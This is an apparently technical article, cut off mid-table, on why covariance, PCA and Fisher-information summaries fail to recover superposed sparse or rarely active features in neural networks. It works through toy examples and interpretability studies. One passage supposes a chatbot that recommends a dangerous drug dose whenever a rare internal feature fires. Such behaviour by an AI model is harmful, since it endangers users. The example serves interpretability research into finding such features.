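# What covariance and Fisher information miss about sparse, superposed and rarely active features

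## Background: features, covariance and Fisher information

A covariance matrix measures how the numbers inside a neural network vary together from one input to the next. A Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Both are second-moment statistics, meaning averages of squares and pairwise products over data. If the quantities inside a network followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their mean and covariance would describe that distribution completely. But many of the properties that a trained network represents seem to be absent from most inputs and strong on a few, which is quite unlike a Gaussian.

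### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of $m$ numbers for each token, called the activation vector or activation, where $m is in the thousands for a large model. An activation is a point in $m$-dimensional space. Its individual coordinates are usually hard to interpret because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated properties of the input.

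The usual alternative is to look for directions in the space, whether or not they line up with the coordinates. Most later work uses the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". It has a direction in activation space, and its strength on a given token sets how far the activation moves along that direction. Elhage and colleagues found "property" hard to define exactly, and they considered three definitions. The one they had in mind as they wrote was that a feature is a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

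When several features are present, their contributions add up. With $n$ features the activation is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\, a_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length one. The switch $b_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. We call $p_i$ the feature's firing rate, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The amplitude $a_i$ is the feature's strength when it is active. A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs, so a feature with $p_i = 0.001$, active on one token in a thousand, is very sparse. The simplest version of the model treats the switches as independent, but in real text they are not, since French words tend to appear with other French words. It also gives each feature a single straight direction, whereas *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites evidence from language models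 that some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts spread over several dimensions. The formula is idealised but useful, because its terms are explicit enough to calculate with.

Nothing in the formula requires $n$ to be smaller than $m$. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so some of the feature directions must overlap. High-dimensional geometry makes this less costly than it sounds, since the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $m$. The price is interference. A network that reads off feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto $d_i$ obtains

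$$d_i^\top x = b_i a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j a_j\, (d_i^\top d_j),$$

which is the wanted strength plus a leak from every other active feature whose direction overlaps. If features are sparse, most of the leaking terms are zero on any one token.

Shi and colleagues work through a small example. Three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of $-\tfrac12$. If one feature is active with strength $t$, the projections onto the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the true one unchanged. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from the one where no feature is active.

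Trained networks find such arrangements, at least when the networks are small. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

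Reading a feature's strength along a known direction is a different problem from finding the direction. An interpretability researcher studying a trained network starts with a sample of activations and doesn't know the directions $d_i$. Features are identifiable from a given set of statistics if those statistics determine the directions uniquely, apart from their order, sign and scale. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature can be perfectly readable to someone who knows the directions and still not be identifiable from the data.

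### Covariance, principal components and whitening

Three averages describe a collection of activations up to second order:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[x], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top] = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over data, and the mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud of activations. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The variance along any unit direction $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. The uncentred second-moment matrix $A$ is the same kind of average, but without subtracting the mean. The difference matters little when the mean is small, but software for studying networks often computes $A$, where a large mean looks like variation.

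Principal component analysis (PCA) creates uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016). The first axis points in the direction where the data vary most, the second in the direction where they vary most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, which form the columns of $U$, and the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are the variances along them. To compress the data, one keeps the first few axes and discards the rest. Applying the same method to $A$ instead of $\Sigma$ gives uncentred PCA.

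Whitening goes a step further and rescales the data so that no direction stands out. It is a linear change of coordinates $z = Tx$ after which the covariance is the identity matrix, with variance one along every direction and no correlation between coordinates. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, start from the condition that $T$ must satisfy, $T^\top T = \Sigma^{-1}$, and show that its solutions are all the matrices of the form

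$$T = Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where $Q$ is any rotation or reflection. There are infinitely many of these. Setting $Q = U^\top$ gives PCA whitening, which lines the new coordinates up with the principal axes. Setting $Q$ to the identity keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original. Kessy and colleagues compare five natural choices and recommend two, but they need extra criteria to do it, since the covariance is equally content with every $Q$. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, gets its criterion from outside the second moments, by searching for the rotation whose coordinates look least Gaussian.

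### The Fisher matrix and its approximations

Covariance describes a network's activations and leaves open what the network does with them. Fisher information concerns the outputs. Take a model with parameters $\theta$ that assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid c)$ to each possible output $y$, such as the next token, given an input $c$. The gradient of the log-probability,

$$s(c,y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid c),$$

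has one entry for each parameter, and that entry is the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ rises as the parameter increases. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of this gradient with itself,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{data}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[s(c,y)\, s(c,y)^\top\big],$$

where the inputs come from the data and the outputs come from the model's own predictions. Under that sampling the average of $s$ is zero, so $F$ is itself a covariance matrix, with gradients in the place of activations.

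The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters. Changing the parameters by a small vector $\delta$ shifts the predictions by about $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F \delta$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $\delta^\top F \delta$ is small, moving the parameters in that direction has little effect on the predictions, on average over the data. For the usual training losses, $F$ also approximates the curvature of the loss, which is why much of the literature refers to "high-curvature" and "low-curvature" directions.

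The *empirical* Fisher matrix replaces the model's sampled outputs with the labels actually observed in the data:

$$\tilde F = \mathbb{E}_{(c,y) \sim \text{data}}\big[s(c,y)\, s(c,y)^\top\big].$$

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ is not a sample estimate of $F$, because the observed labels do not come from the model's distribution (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*). For example, if a one-parameter regression model predicts $\theta c$ with noise of variance one, then $s = (y - \theta c)\,c$. Averaged over the model's own outputs, $s^2$ is $c^2$, but computed from the observed labels, it is $c^2$ times the squared prediction error. If the model fits every training point exactly, the empirical Fisher is therefore zero, although the predictions are just as sensitive to $\theta$. Statisticians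 often call $F$ "empirical" too, because its inputs are real data. Kunstner and colleagues criticized the use of $\tilde F$ in training algorithms. It remains common for ranking parameters by importance, since it needs no extra sampling.

Size is the obstacle to using either matrix whole. A model with seven billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The diagonal Fisher keeps only the entries

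$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_j^2\big],$$

one importance number per parameter, and ignores every interaction between parameters.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced it as a way to speed up training. Consider one layer that multiplies its input activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output $Wx$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $g x^\top$, so each weight's gradient is a product of one number from the forward pass and one from the backward pass. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average of a product of four such numbers, and K-FAC splits it in two:

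$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\big[x x^\top \otimes g g^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[x x^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[g g^\top\big] = A \otimes G .$$

The Kronecker product $A \otimes G$ is the matrix made by replacing each entry of $A$ with that entry times $G$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact Fisher block has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have 34 million. $A$ is the uncentred second-moment matrix of the activations, so K-FAC misses whatever that matrix misses. The approximation also treats products of activations as unrelated to products of gradients. Martens and Grosse doubted that any realistic assumptions would make the approximation exact, but they found it fairly accurate in practice and showed that its error would vanish if activations and gradients were jointly Gaussian.

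### Why people compute these summaries

Most uses of the diagonal Fisher treat it as a price list for changing parameters. In pruning, which shrinks a model by setting parameters to zero, the estimated damage from deleting parameter $j$ is $\tfrac12 \theta_j^2 F_{jj}$, and the cheapest parameters go first. Elastic weight consolidation protects old skills while a network learns a new task. It adds to the new training loss a penalty

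$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_{jj}\,(\theta_j - \hat\theta_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the parameters learned on the old task, $F$ comes from the old task's data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Parameters with a large $F_{jj}$ stay close to their old values and the others are free to move. Fisher merging combines several models into one by averaging their parameters, with the Fisher values as weights.

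These methods have a decent record. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested the diagonal of the empirical Fisher in six experiments on pruning, merging, continual learning and related tasks. In each experiment, using the diagonal worked better than a baseline without it, such as random pruning or unweighted model averaging, though the margin was slight in one of the two merging experiments. However, a summary can do well on an average score over common inputs and still misjudge the parameters that matter for rare ones.

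Researchers also use second moments to look for interpretable structure, often starting with PCA of activations to find meaningful directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, collected over about 20 million tokens, to split a language model's weight matrices into components and rank them by curvature. The ranking averages over the whole sample, so it favours components that many inputs use in the same way over components that strongly affect only a few.

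### Two separate losses

Second moments do not determine which superposed features produced the activations, because many different sets of features share the same covariance. More data does not help, since the ambiguity remains even when we know the covariance exactly. PCA cannot recover the features either. In an $m$-dimensional activation space it returns at most $m$ orthogonal directions, whereas superposed features number more than $m$ and overlap.

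Second, a feature with firing rate $p$ and amplitude $a$ contributes $p a^2$ along its own direction in an uncentred second-moment matrix. A feature of amplitude 1 contributes 0.5 if it fires on half of all tokens, but only 0.00001 if it fires on one token in 100,000. The rarer feature would need an amplitude of about 224 to contribute 0.5. Because amplitude is squared, a handful of massive activations, which are values thousands of times the typical size, can outweigh everything else.

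Either loss can occur without the other. A frequent feature in superposition contributes a lot to the covariance, but its direction cannot be recovered from the covariance. PCA can identify a rare feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others and whose variance is distinct, but it ranks that feature near the bottom, so a researcher who keeps only the top components will discard it.

The opposing view is that second moments may be nearly enough for ordinary inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) lends support to this view. Its method estimates the average output of wide, untrained networks on Gaussian inputs by passing the mean and covariance from layer to layer, along with a few higher-order statistics, called cumulants, for greater accuracy. For the same amount of computation, this method came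 closer to the true average than running sampled inputs through the network.

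## Why covariance cannot tell superposed sparse features from Gaussian noise

The covariance of a set of independent features depends only on each feature's direction and variance. Once those are fixed, nothing else about the features affects it, including how often they fire. Many different sets of features can therefore produce the same covariance, and so can Gaussian noise with no features in it.

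### The covariance of independent sparse features

Write $f_i = b_i a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ on a given token, so that the activation is $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$. Suppose that the features are independent and that a feature's amplitude does not depend on its switch. Because $b_i$ is either 0 or 1, its square equals itself. The average strength is then $p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a_i]$ and the average squared strength is $p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$, which gives the variance

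$$\sigma_i^2 = p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] - p_i^2\,(\mathbb{E}[a_i])^2 .$$

Independent features have zero covariance with one another, so the cross terms vanish and each feature contributes one term of its own:

$$\Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i^2\, d_i d_i^\top .$$

The firing rate affects the covariance only through $\sigma_i^2$, where a change in amplitude can offset it. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred with amplitude 1 has variance $0.01 - 0.0001 = 0.0099$. A feature that fires on half of all tokens with amplitude 0.199 has the same variance, so replacing the sparse feature with the frequent one leaves the covariance unchanged.

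Elhage and colleagues trained two small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, to represent 20 features of declining importance in five dimensions. One was linear and the other applied a ReLU to its output. The linear network kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The average squared error of a linear reconstruction depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, and making all the features equally sparser multiplies that covariance by a constant, which leaves the best linear solution unchanged. The ReLU network's error also depends on the rest of the distribution, and it began to represent features in superposition as sparsity increased.

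### Many dictionaries, one covariance

A dictionary is a list of feature directions. Scale each direction by its feature's standard deviation and put the results side by side as the columns of an $m \times n$ matrix $H$, so that column $i$ is $\sigma_i d_i$. The formula for the covariance becomes $\Sigma = H H^\top$. Now take any $n \times n$ rotation or reflection $R$, which satisfies $R R^\top = I$, and replace $H$ by $HR$:

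$$(HR)(HR)^\top = H R R^\top H^\top = H H^\top = \Sigma .$$

Each column of $HR$ is a new scaled direction that mixes the columns of $H$. The covariance can't be used to rule out these new directions. The length of each new column is a standard deviation, which some combination of firing rate and amplitude can always produce.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. Rotating the first pair by 45 degrees gives the second, with each combination divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and the rotated pair has the same covariance as the original.

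A covariance matrix can supply far fewer equations than are needed to determine the features. A unit-length direction in $m$ dimensions has $m-1$ unknowns, and the feature's variance adds one more, so $n$ features have $mn$ unknowns. Because the covariance matrix is symmetric, it has at most $m(m+1)/2$ distinct entries. With $m = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $n = 100{,}000$ features, there are 410 million unknowns and 8.4 million equations. The mean adds only 4,096 more equations.

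There are too few equations even without superposition, and superposition makes the shortfall worse. When $n = m$, the unknowns still outnumber the equations by $m(m-1)/2$, the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in $m$ dimensions.

Engineers encountered this problem in blind source separation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The task there is to recover several signals, such as the voices of people in a room, from recordings that each contain a mixture of them. The tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016) finds that second-order statistics identify the mixing matrix only up to an orthogonal factor, which is the $R$ above. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026) starts its analysis from whitened data, where only this factor remains unknown.

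Independent component analysis (ICA) can resolve the rotation only because it assumes non-Gaussian sources, which Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, calls its fundamental difference from classical multivariate methods. If the sources were Gaussian, no statistic of any order would help, because rotating independent Gaussian variables of equal variance gives another set of independent Gaussian variables. Sparse features are non-Gaussian, so their distribution does contain information about their directions, but reducing the data to a covariance discards it.

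### Three features in a plane

The three directions 120 degrees apart that Shi and colleagues used as an example make a good test case, since every quantity can be worked out by hand. Let each feature fire independently on one token in a hundred, with amplitude 1. Each has variance 0.0099. For three unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, the sum of the matrices $d_i d_i^\top$ is $\tfrac32 I$, so

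$$\Sigma = 0.0099 \times \tfrac32\, I = 0.01485\, I .$$

The three directions sum to zero, so the mean is zero. A Gaussian centred on the origin with variance 0.01485 in every direction has the same mean and covariance.

The two clouds look very different. With three sparse features, the activation is exactly at the origin on 97.03 percent of tokens, nearly always because no feature is active. On the other 2.97 percent, it is at one of six points at distance 1 from the origin. Three of these are the ends of the feature directions, reached when one feature is active, and the other three are opposite them, reached when the other two features are active together. Points drawn from the Gaussian cloud never land exactly on the origin, but most lie within about 0.15 of it, and the chance of one lying at distance 1 or more is about $2.4 \times 10^{-15}$.

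Other sets of features have the same covariance too:

| Source of the activations | Covariance | Share exactly at the origin | Share at distance 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features at 120°, firing rate 0.01, amplitude 1 | $0.01485\,I$ | 97.03% | 2.97% |
| Three features at 120°, firing rate 0.5, amplitude 0.199 | $0.01485\,I$ | 25% | 0% |
| Two features at 90°, firing rate 0.01, amplitude 1.225 | $0.01485\,I$ | 98.01% | 1.99% |
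| Round Gaussian cloud | $0.01485\,I$ | 0% | about $2.4 \times 10^{-13}$% |

Two of the rows have three features in superposition and one has two features without superposition, so the covariance does not determine even the number of features. (The two-feature cloud has a slightly different mean, but this difference disappears if the strengths are positive and negative equally often.) Rotating any of these arrangements by any angle leaves the covariance unchanged. Because the variance is the same in every direction, PCA has no preferred axes, and on a finite sample it returns a perpendicular pair determined by sampling noise. The sparse clouds do differ from the Gaussian one in their cumulants beyond the second.

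Three perfectly evenly spaced directions are a special case, but many random directions give a similar result. Suppose 100,000 features with equal variances point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Random-matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the covariance will fall between about 0.64 and 1.45 times their average, so the cloud is not quite round. But its principal axes reflect chance crowding among the directions, and each axis mixes a great many features.

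### Why single projections also look Gaussian

A plot of the three-feature cloud makes it obvious that the cloud is not Gaussian. But real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a researcher can only look at a few directions at a time, for instance with a histogram of one neuron's values. Such histograms can look Gaussian even when the underlying features are very sparse.

Let $u$ be a direction of length one. The projection of the activation onto it is

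$$y = u^\top x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i c_i , \qquad c_i = u^\top d_i .$$

If many features are active on each token and none of them dominates, $y$ is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is close to Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues made this point in a footnote about generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, whose internal variables are often assumed to be Gaussian. Sparse variables are very non-Gaussian, but a superposition of many of them looks more Gaussian, so they suggested that the assumption might force some of these models to use superposition. They also list as an open question whether any statistical test can detect superposition.

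*Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) covers a much wider class of data. It proves that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian when the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and pairs of them are nearly orthogonal. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) shows that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Both results concern the limit as the number of dimensions grows, and *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points in a fixed number of dimensions.

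The reason is that projecting an activation of length $r$ onto a random direction in a high-dimensional space gives a nearly Gaussian value with variance $r^2/m$, whatever the activation's structure. Once the direction is fixed, the projections of many activations behave like independent draws if the activations are nearly orthogonal to each other, and the draws come from about the same Gaussian if the activations have about the same length. A histogram of the projections is then approximately Gaussian. If the lengths vary, the histogram is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths.

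Superposed sparse features can meet both conditions quite well. If the features have the same 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and each fires on one token in a thousand with amplitude 1, then about 100 features are active on a typical token, give or take 10. The squared length of the activation is therefore near 100 and varies by roughly 10 percent. Two tokens share an active feature only about one time in ten, and the cosine similarity of their activations is typically around 0.016.

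Excess kurtosis measures how far such a projection is from a Gaussian. It is the fourth cumulant,

$$\kappa_4(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mathbb{E}y)^4\big] - 3\,\mathrm{Var}(y)^2 ,$$

divided by the squared variance. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with heavier tails. Cumulants are convenient here because the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their fourth cumulants, and multiplying a variable by $c$ multiplies its fourth cumulant by $c^4$. A rare feature with firing rate $p$ and amplitude $a$ has variance close to $p a^2$ and fourth cumulant close to $p a^4$. If all features share the same $p$ and $a$, then

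$$\text{excess kurtosis of } y \;\approx\; \frac{p\,a^4 \sum_i c_i^4}{\big(p\,a^2 \sum_i c_i^2\big)^2} .$$

For random directions in $m$ dimensions, $c_i^2$ averages $1/m$ and $c_i^4$ averages about $3/m^2$. Substituting these gives

$$\text{excess kurtosis of } y \;\approx\; \frac{n p a^4 \cdot 3/m^2}{(n p a^2/m)^2} \;=\; \frac{3}{np} \;=\; \frac{3}{L},$$

where $L = np$ is the mean number of features active on a token. The amplitude and the number of dimensions both cancel. What matters is how many features are active at once, and the sparsity of each individual feature has no effect beyond that.

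An example in Dümbgen and Zerial leads to the same answer. They consider independent coordinates that are each rarely nonzero, with an average of $\lambda$ nonzero coordinates per vector. In high dimensions, a typical projection becomes a mixture of centred Gaussians whose variance follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. The excess kurtosis of any mixture of centred Gaussians is three times the variance of the components' variances, divided by the square of their mean. For a Poisson distribution this is $3\lambda/\lambda^2 = 3/\lambda$.

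With 100 active features per token, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is about 0.03. About 0.29 percent of values would then lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27 percent for a Gaussian, a difference too small to notice on a histogram. Varying amplitudes multiply the excess kurtosis by $\mathbb{E}[a^4]/\mathbb{E}[a^2]^2$. This factor is 6 if amplitudes follow an exponential distribution, which would raise the excess kurtosis to about 0.18.

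A departure this small is still measurable. For Gaussian data, the standard error of an estimated excess kurtosis is about $\sqrt{24/N}$ with $N$ independent samples, so about 107,000 tokens would put a true value of 0.03 two standard errors from zero. Interpretability researchers routinely collect far more. Interpreting the result is harder, because a Gaussian cloud whose overall scale varied from token to token would also have heavy tails along every direction, without containing any features. A nearly Gaussian histogram isn't evidence of superposition either, because Dümbgen and Zerial's sparse coordinates are at right angles to each other and their typical projections can still look Gaussian. They also warn that several normal-looking projections are a poor reason to believe that a whole distribution is normal.

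Although most projections are close to Gaussian, the projection $y$ may be far from Gaussian when $u$ is the direction of a sparse feature, because that feature enters the sum at full strength while the others enter weakly. Searching random directions is very unlikely to find such a $u$, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given feature.

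### Cases where second moments do find features

The rotation argument places no restrictions on the alternative dictionary. Extra knowledge about the features can rule out most of the alternatives, sometimes leaving only one.

In the simplest case, the directions $d_i$ are orthogonal, and the formula $\Sigma = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 d_i d_i^\top$ is already an eigendecomposition of the covariance. When the variances $\sigma_i^2$ are all different, the eigenvectors are unique apart from their signs, so PCA recovers the features exactly, however sparse they are. If two variances are equal, PCA finds the plane containing the two features but not their directions within it.

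When features are even slightly non-orthogonal, PCA can miss their directions by a wide margin if their variances are similar. Suppose two features in a plane are 80 degrees apart instead of 90. If the weaker one has a tenth of the variance of the stronger, the first principal axis is only about 1 degree away from the stronger feature. With half the variance, the error is 9 degrees, and with nine-tenths, it is 32 degrees. In superposition, at least some feature directions must overlap, and a layer with very many features is bound to contain many with similar variances, so PCA is an unreliable way to find superposed features.

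Another approach uses the order of the samples in time. *Blind Source Separation* describes a method that compares the whitened data with a delayed copy of itself. For text, this would mean averaging the products of activations $k$ tokens apart. A feature such as "is written in French" persists for a whole passage, while "mentions a dog" might last for a word or two, so they correlate differently with their own later values. Whitening makes the feature directions orthogonal, and these different correlations then identify each one, much as different variances do in PCA. The method uses only second moments and requires the sources to be uncorrelated, but not fully independent. However, whitening can make the directions orthogonal only if there are no more of them than dimensions, so the method in this form fails under superposition.

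Correlated features are a different kind of exception, because a covariance matrix reflects correlations between features. If $D$ is the matrix of feature directions and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the feature strengths, then $\Sigma = D S D^\top$, and the off-diagonal entries of $S$ hold information about which features occur together.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how networks use this. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and represented each chunk of text as a list of ones and zeros marking which of these words it contained. They then trained autoencoders to compress these lists into far fewer dimensions. Each word's presence is a feature, so the true features are known, and their correlations are those of real text.

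Prieto and colleagues found that interference between correlated features can be useful, whereas the usual account of superposition treats interference as noise that a network has to filter out. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so when their directions overlap, interference from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". They call this constructive interference. In the extreme case where the feature covariance has rank no higher than the number of dimensions $m$, a linear autoencoder that projects onto the principal components reconstructs every feature perfectly. The interference on each feature is then proportional to that feature's own strength.

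For example, words associated with the Beatles are too infrequent to get nearly independent dimensions. The network barely reconstructed them when they were presented alone, but in context its reconstruction explained more than half of their variance. In 81 percent of the test samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

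Constructive interference can also arrange activations in visible shapes. The word January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and PCA on the twelve month words arranges them in a circle. The network's learned directions for those words also form a circle. A linear decoder could recover the months with 98 percent of their variance explained, although no two of the directions were orthogonal. Tight compression and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, both encourage such solutions. Weight decay does so because projecting onto a few principal components takes smaller weights than giving every feature its own full-length direction.

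A covariance matrix can therefore contain real semantic structure, such as the ring of months that PCA reveals, but only at the level of groups. Each of the two principal axes contrasts one part of the year with another, and neither is the feature for a month. Prieto and colleagues could label the points on the circle because they already knew the twelve directions. With only the compressed activations, both $D$ and $S$ are unknown. The ambiguity is greater than for independent features, because any invertible mixing of the directions, not only a rotation, leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged if $S$ changes to match.

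In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover only 522 words to their threshold, and these were the most frequent ones. Another 4,073 words were in what they call non-linear superposition, where recovery depends on a non-linear decoder.

They separate both groups from a third kind of structure, which can arise without correlations in the data. A network trained to add numbers on a clock face represents the sine and cosine of certain angles, which form a circle when plotted against each other. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that held these values and removed the rest of the embedding space, accuracy was 94 percent. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 3 percent. Such quantities are few and rarely zero, so they have little in common with sparse features in superposition.

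### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find features from second moments. Their method, LIB, can be understood as a way to choose the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined.

LIB works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, it runs PCA, drops the directions with almost no variance and whitens the rest. It then computes Jacobians, which are tables of how fast each quantity in the next layer changes as the activation moves along each direction in the current one. LIB stacks the Jacobians from all the data points and uses the singular vectors of the result as new axes, which amounts to an uncentred PCA of gradients instead of activations. It discards directions that have no effect on the next layer and scales the others by how much effect they have.

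By the counting argument, a second matrix helps when there is no superposition. Two symmetric matrices contain $m(m+1)$ numbers, enough to determine $m$ directions and their variances. Whether these are the right directions depends on further assumptions about how the features affect the next layer. If there are more than $m+1$ features, there are still too few numbers, and the method returns at most $m$ directions in any case. Bushnaq and colleagues knew about this limit. They considered both superposition and a basis with no more features than dimensions possible, and chose to test the second because it was simpler.

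Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with plain PCA on several networks, including five small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. In these transformers, LIB was better at leaving out directions that the network did not use. In the middle layer, across all five transformers, PCA included about 14 such directions and LIB included 3. LIB's directions did not consistently come closer to representing a single frequency each. Across the attention layer, the network always needed fewer connections between directions to keep its accuracy with LIB than with PCA, but across the following layer this was true in only three of the five transformers.

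The advantage was clearer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In five simple classifiers, LIB needed fewer connections than PCA at every layer. It also isolated a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this information over several directions. To check the interpretation, Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along this direction to the average for the correct category, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent.

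Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to two language models, GPT2-small, with 85 million parameters by their count, and Tinystories-1M, with about one million. In GPT2-small, the first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text. The other directions they examined were not particularly interpretable, and PCA gave similar results. With either basis, they could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections with a modest loss in prediction quality. LIB did slightly better than PCA in some layers of GPT2-small and more consistently so in Tinystories-1M, but they judged that even the better result would not enable new kinds of interpretability work.

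Superposition is one possible explanation for this result. Bushnaq and colleagues speculated that the assumption of no more features than dimensions was wrong for language models. If so, LIB was bound to fail, because no choice of $m$ axes can match more than $m$ features. But a basis without superposition might also exist, and LIB might have missed it. Bushnaq and colleagues described the singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians as a guess at the best basis for a whole dataset, with no proof that it gives the sparsest connections. They also computed the Jacobians for GPT2-small on only about 512,000 tokens, and suggested that the smaller model's better results might be partly due to a larger dataset.

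The comparison with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) points somewhat more towards superposition. An SAE learns a dictionary with more directions than the activation space has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of those directions. It therefore relies on sparsity, which a covariance matrix does not record. Bushnaq and colleagues' subjective impression was that SAE features were easier to interpret than LIB's. After the negative result, they planned to generalise LIB to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, which would require more information than LIB's two matrices contain.

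## Why a rarely active feature barely changes the covariance

A covariance matrix can fail to reveal a feature because of superposition, but a feature that overlaps with no other is also hard to find if it is active on very few tokens.

### Weight in proportion to firing rate

A feature that fires with probability $p$ and constant amplitude $a$ adds $p(1-p)a^2$ to the variance along its direction. When $p$ is small, this is almost exactly $pa^2$, so halving the firing rate roughly halves the feature's contribution. Rare activations can still have a large effect if they are enormous. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), fewer than one token in a thousand would have dominated a sum of squared errors if the analysis had included them.

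The quantity $pa^2$ does not measure a feature's consequences. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug whenever a particular feature is active. If the feature fires half as often, the chatbot gives half as many dangerous answers, but each one is as dangerous as before. Someone who wants to know whether the chatbot can ever give such an answer needs to find the feature however rarely it fires.

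### A worked example

Suppose a researcher samples activations with 4,096 dimensions on a million tokens. One feature has amplitude 10 and fires on one token in 100,000. Everything else forms a Gaussian background with variance 1 in every direction. The feature adds $0.00001 \times 10^2 = 0.001$ to the variance along its direction, raising it from 1 to 1.001.

When a variance of 1 is estimated from $N$ independent Gaussian values, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/N}$, or about 0.0014 for a million tokens. The feature adds less than this to the variance, so even a researcher who knows its direction cannot tell from the variance whether the feature exists.

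Yet the feature fires about ten times in the sample, and each time the activation lies about ten standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian variable takes a value that large about once in $10^{23}$ draws, so a single firing would be enough to rule out a purely Gaussian background. Statistics based on higher powers register these few tokens much more strongly:

| Statistic along the feature's direction | Added by the feature | Standard error | Ratio |
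|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $pa = 0.0001$ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Variance | $pa^2 = 0.001$ | 0.0014 | 0.7 |
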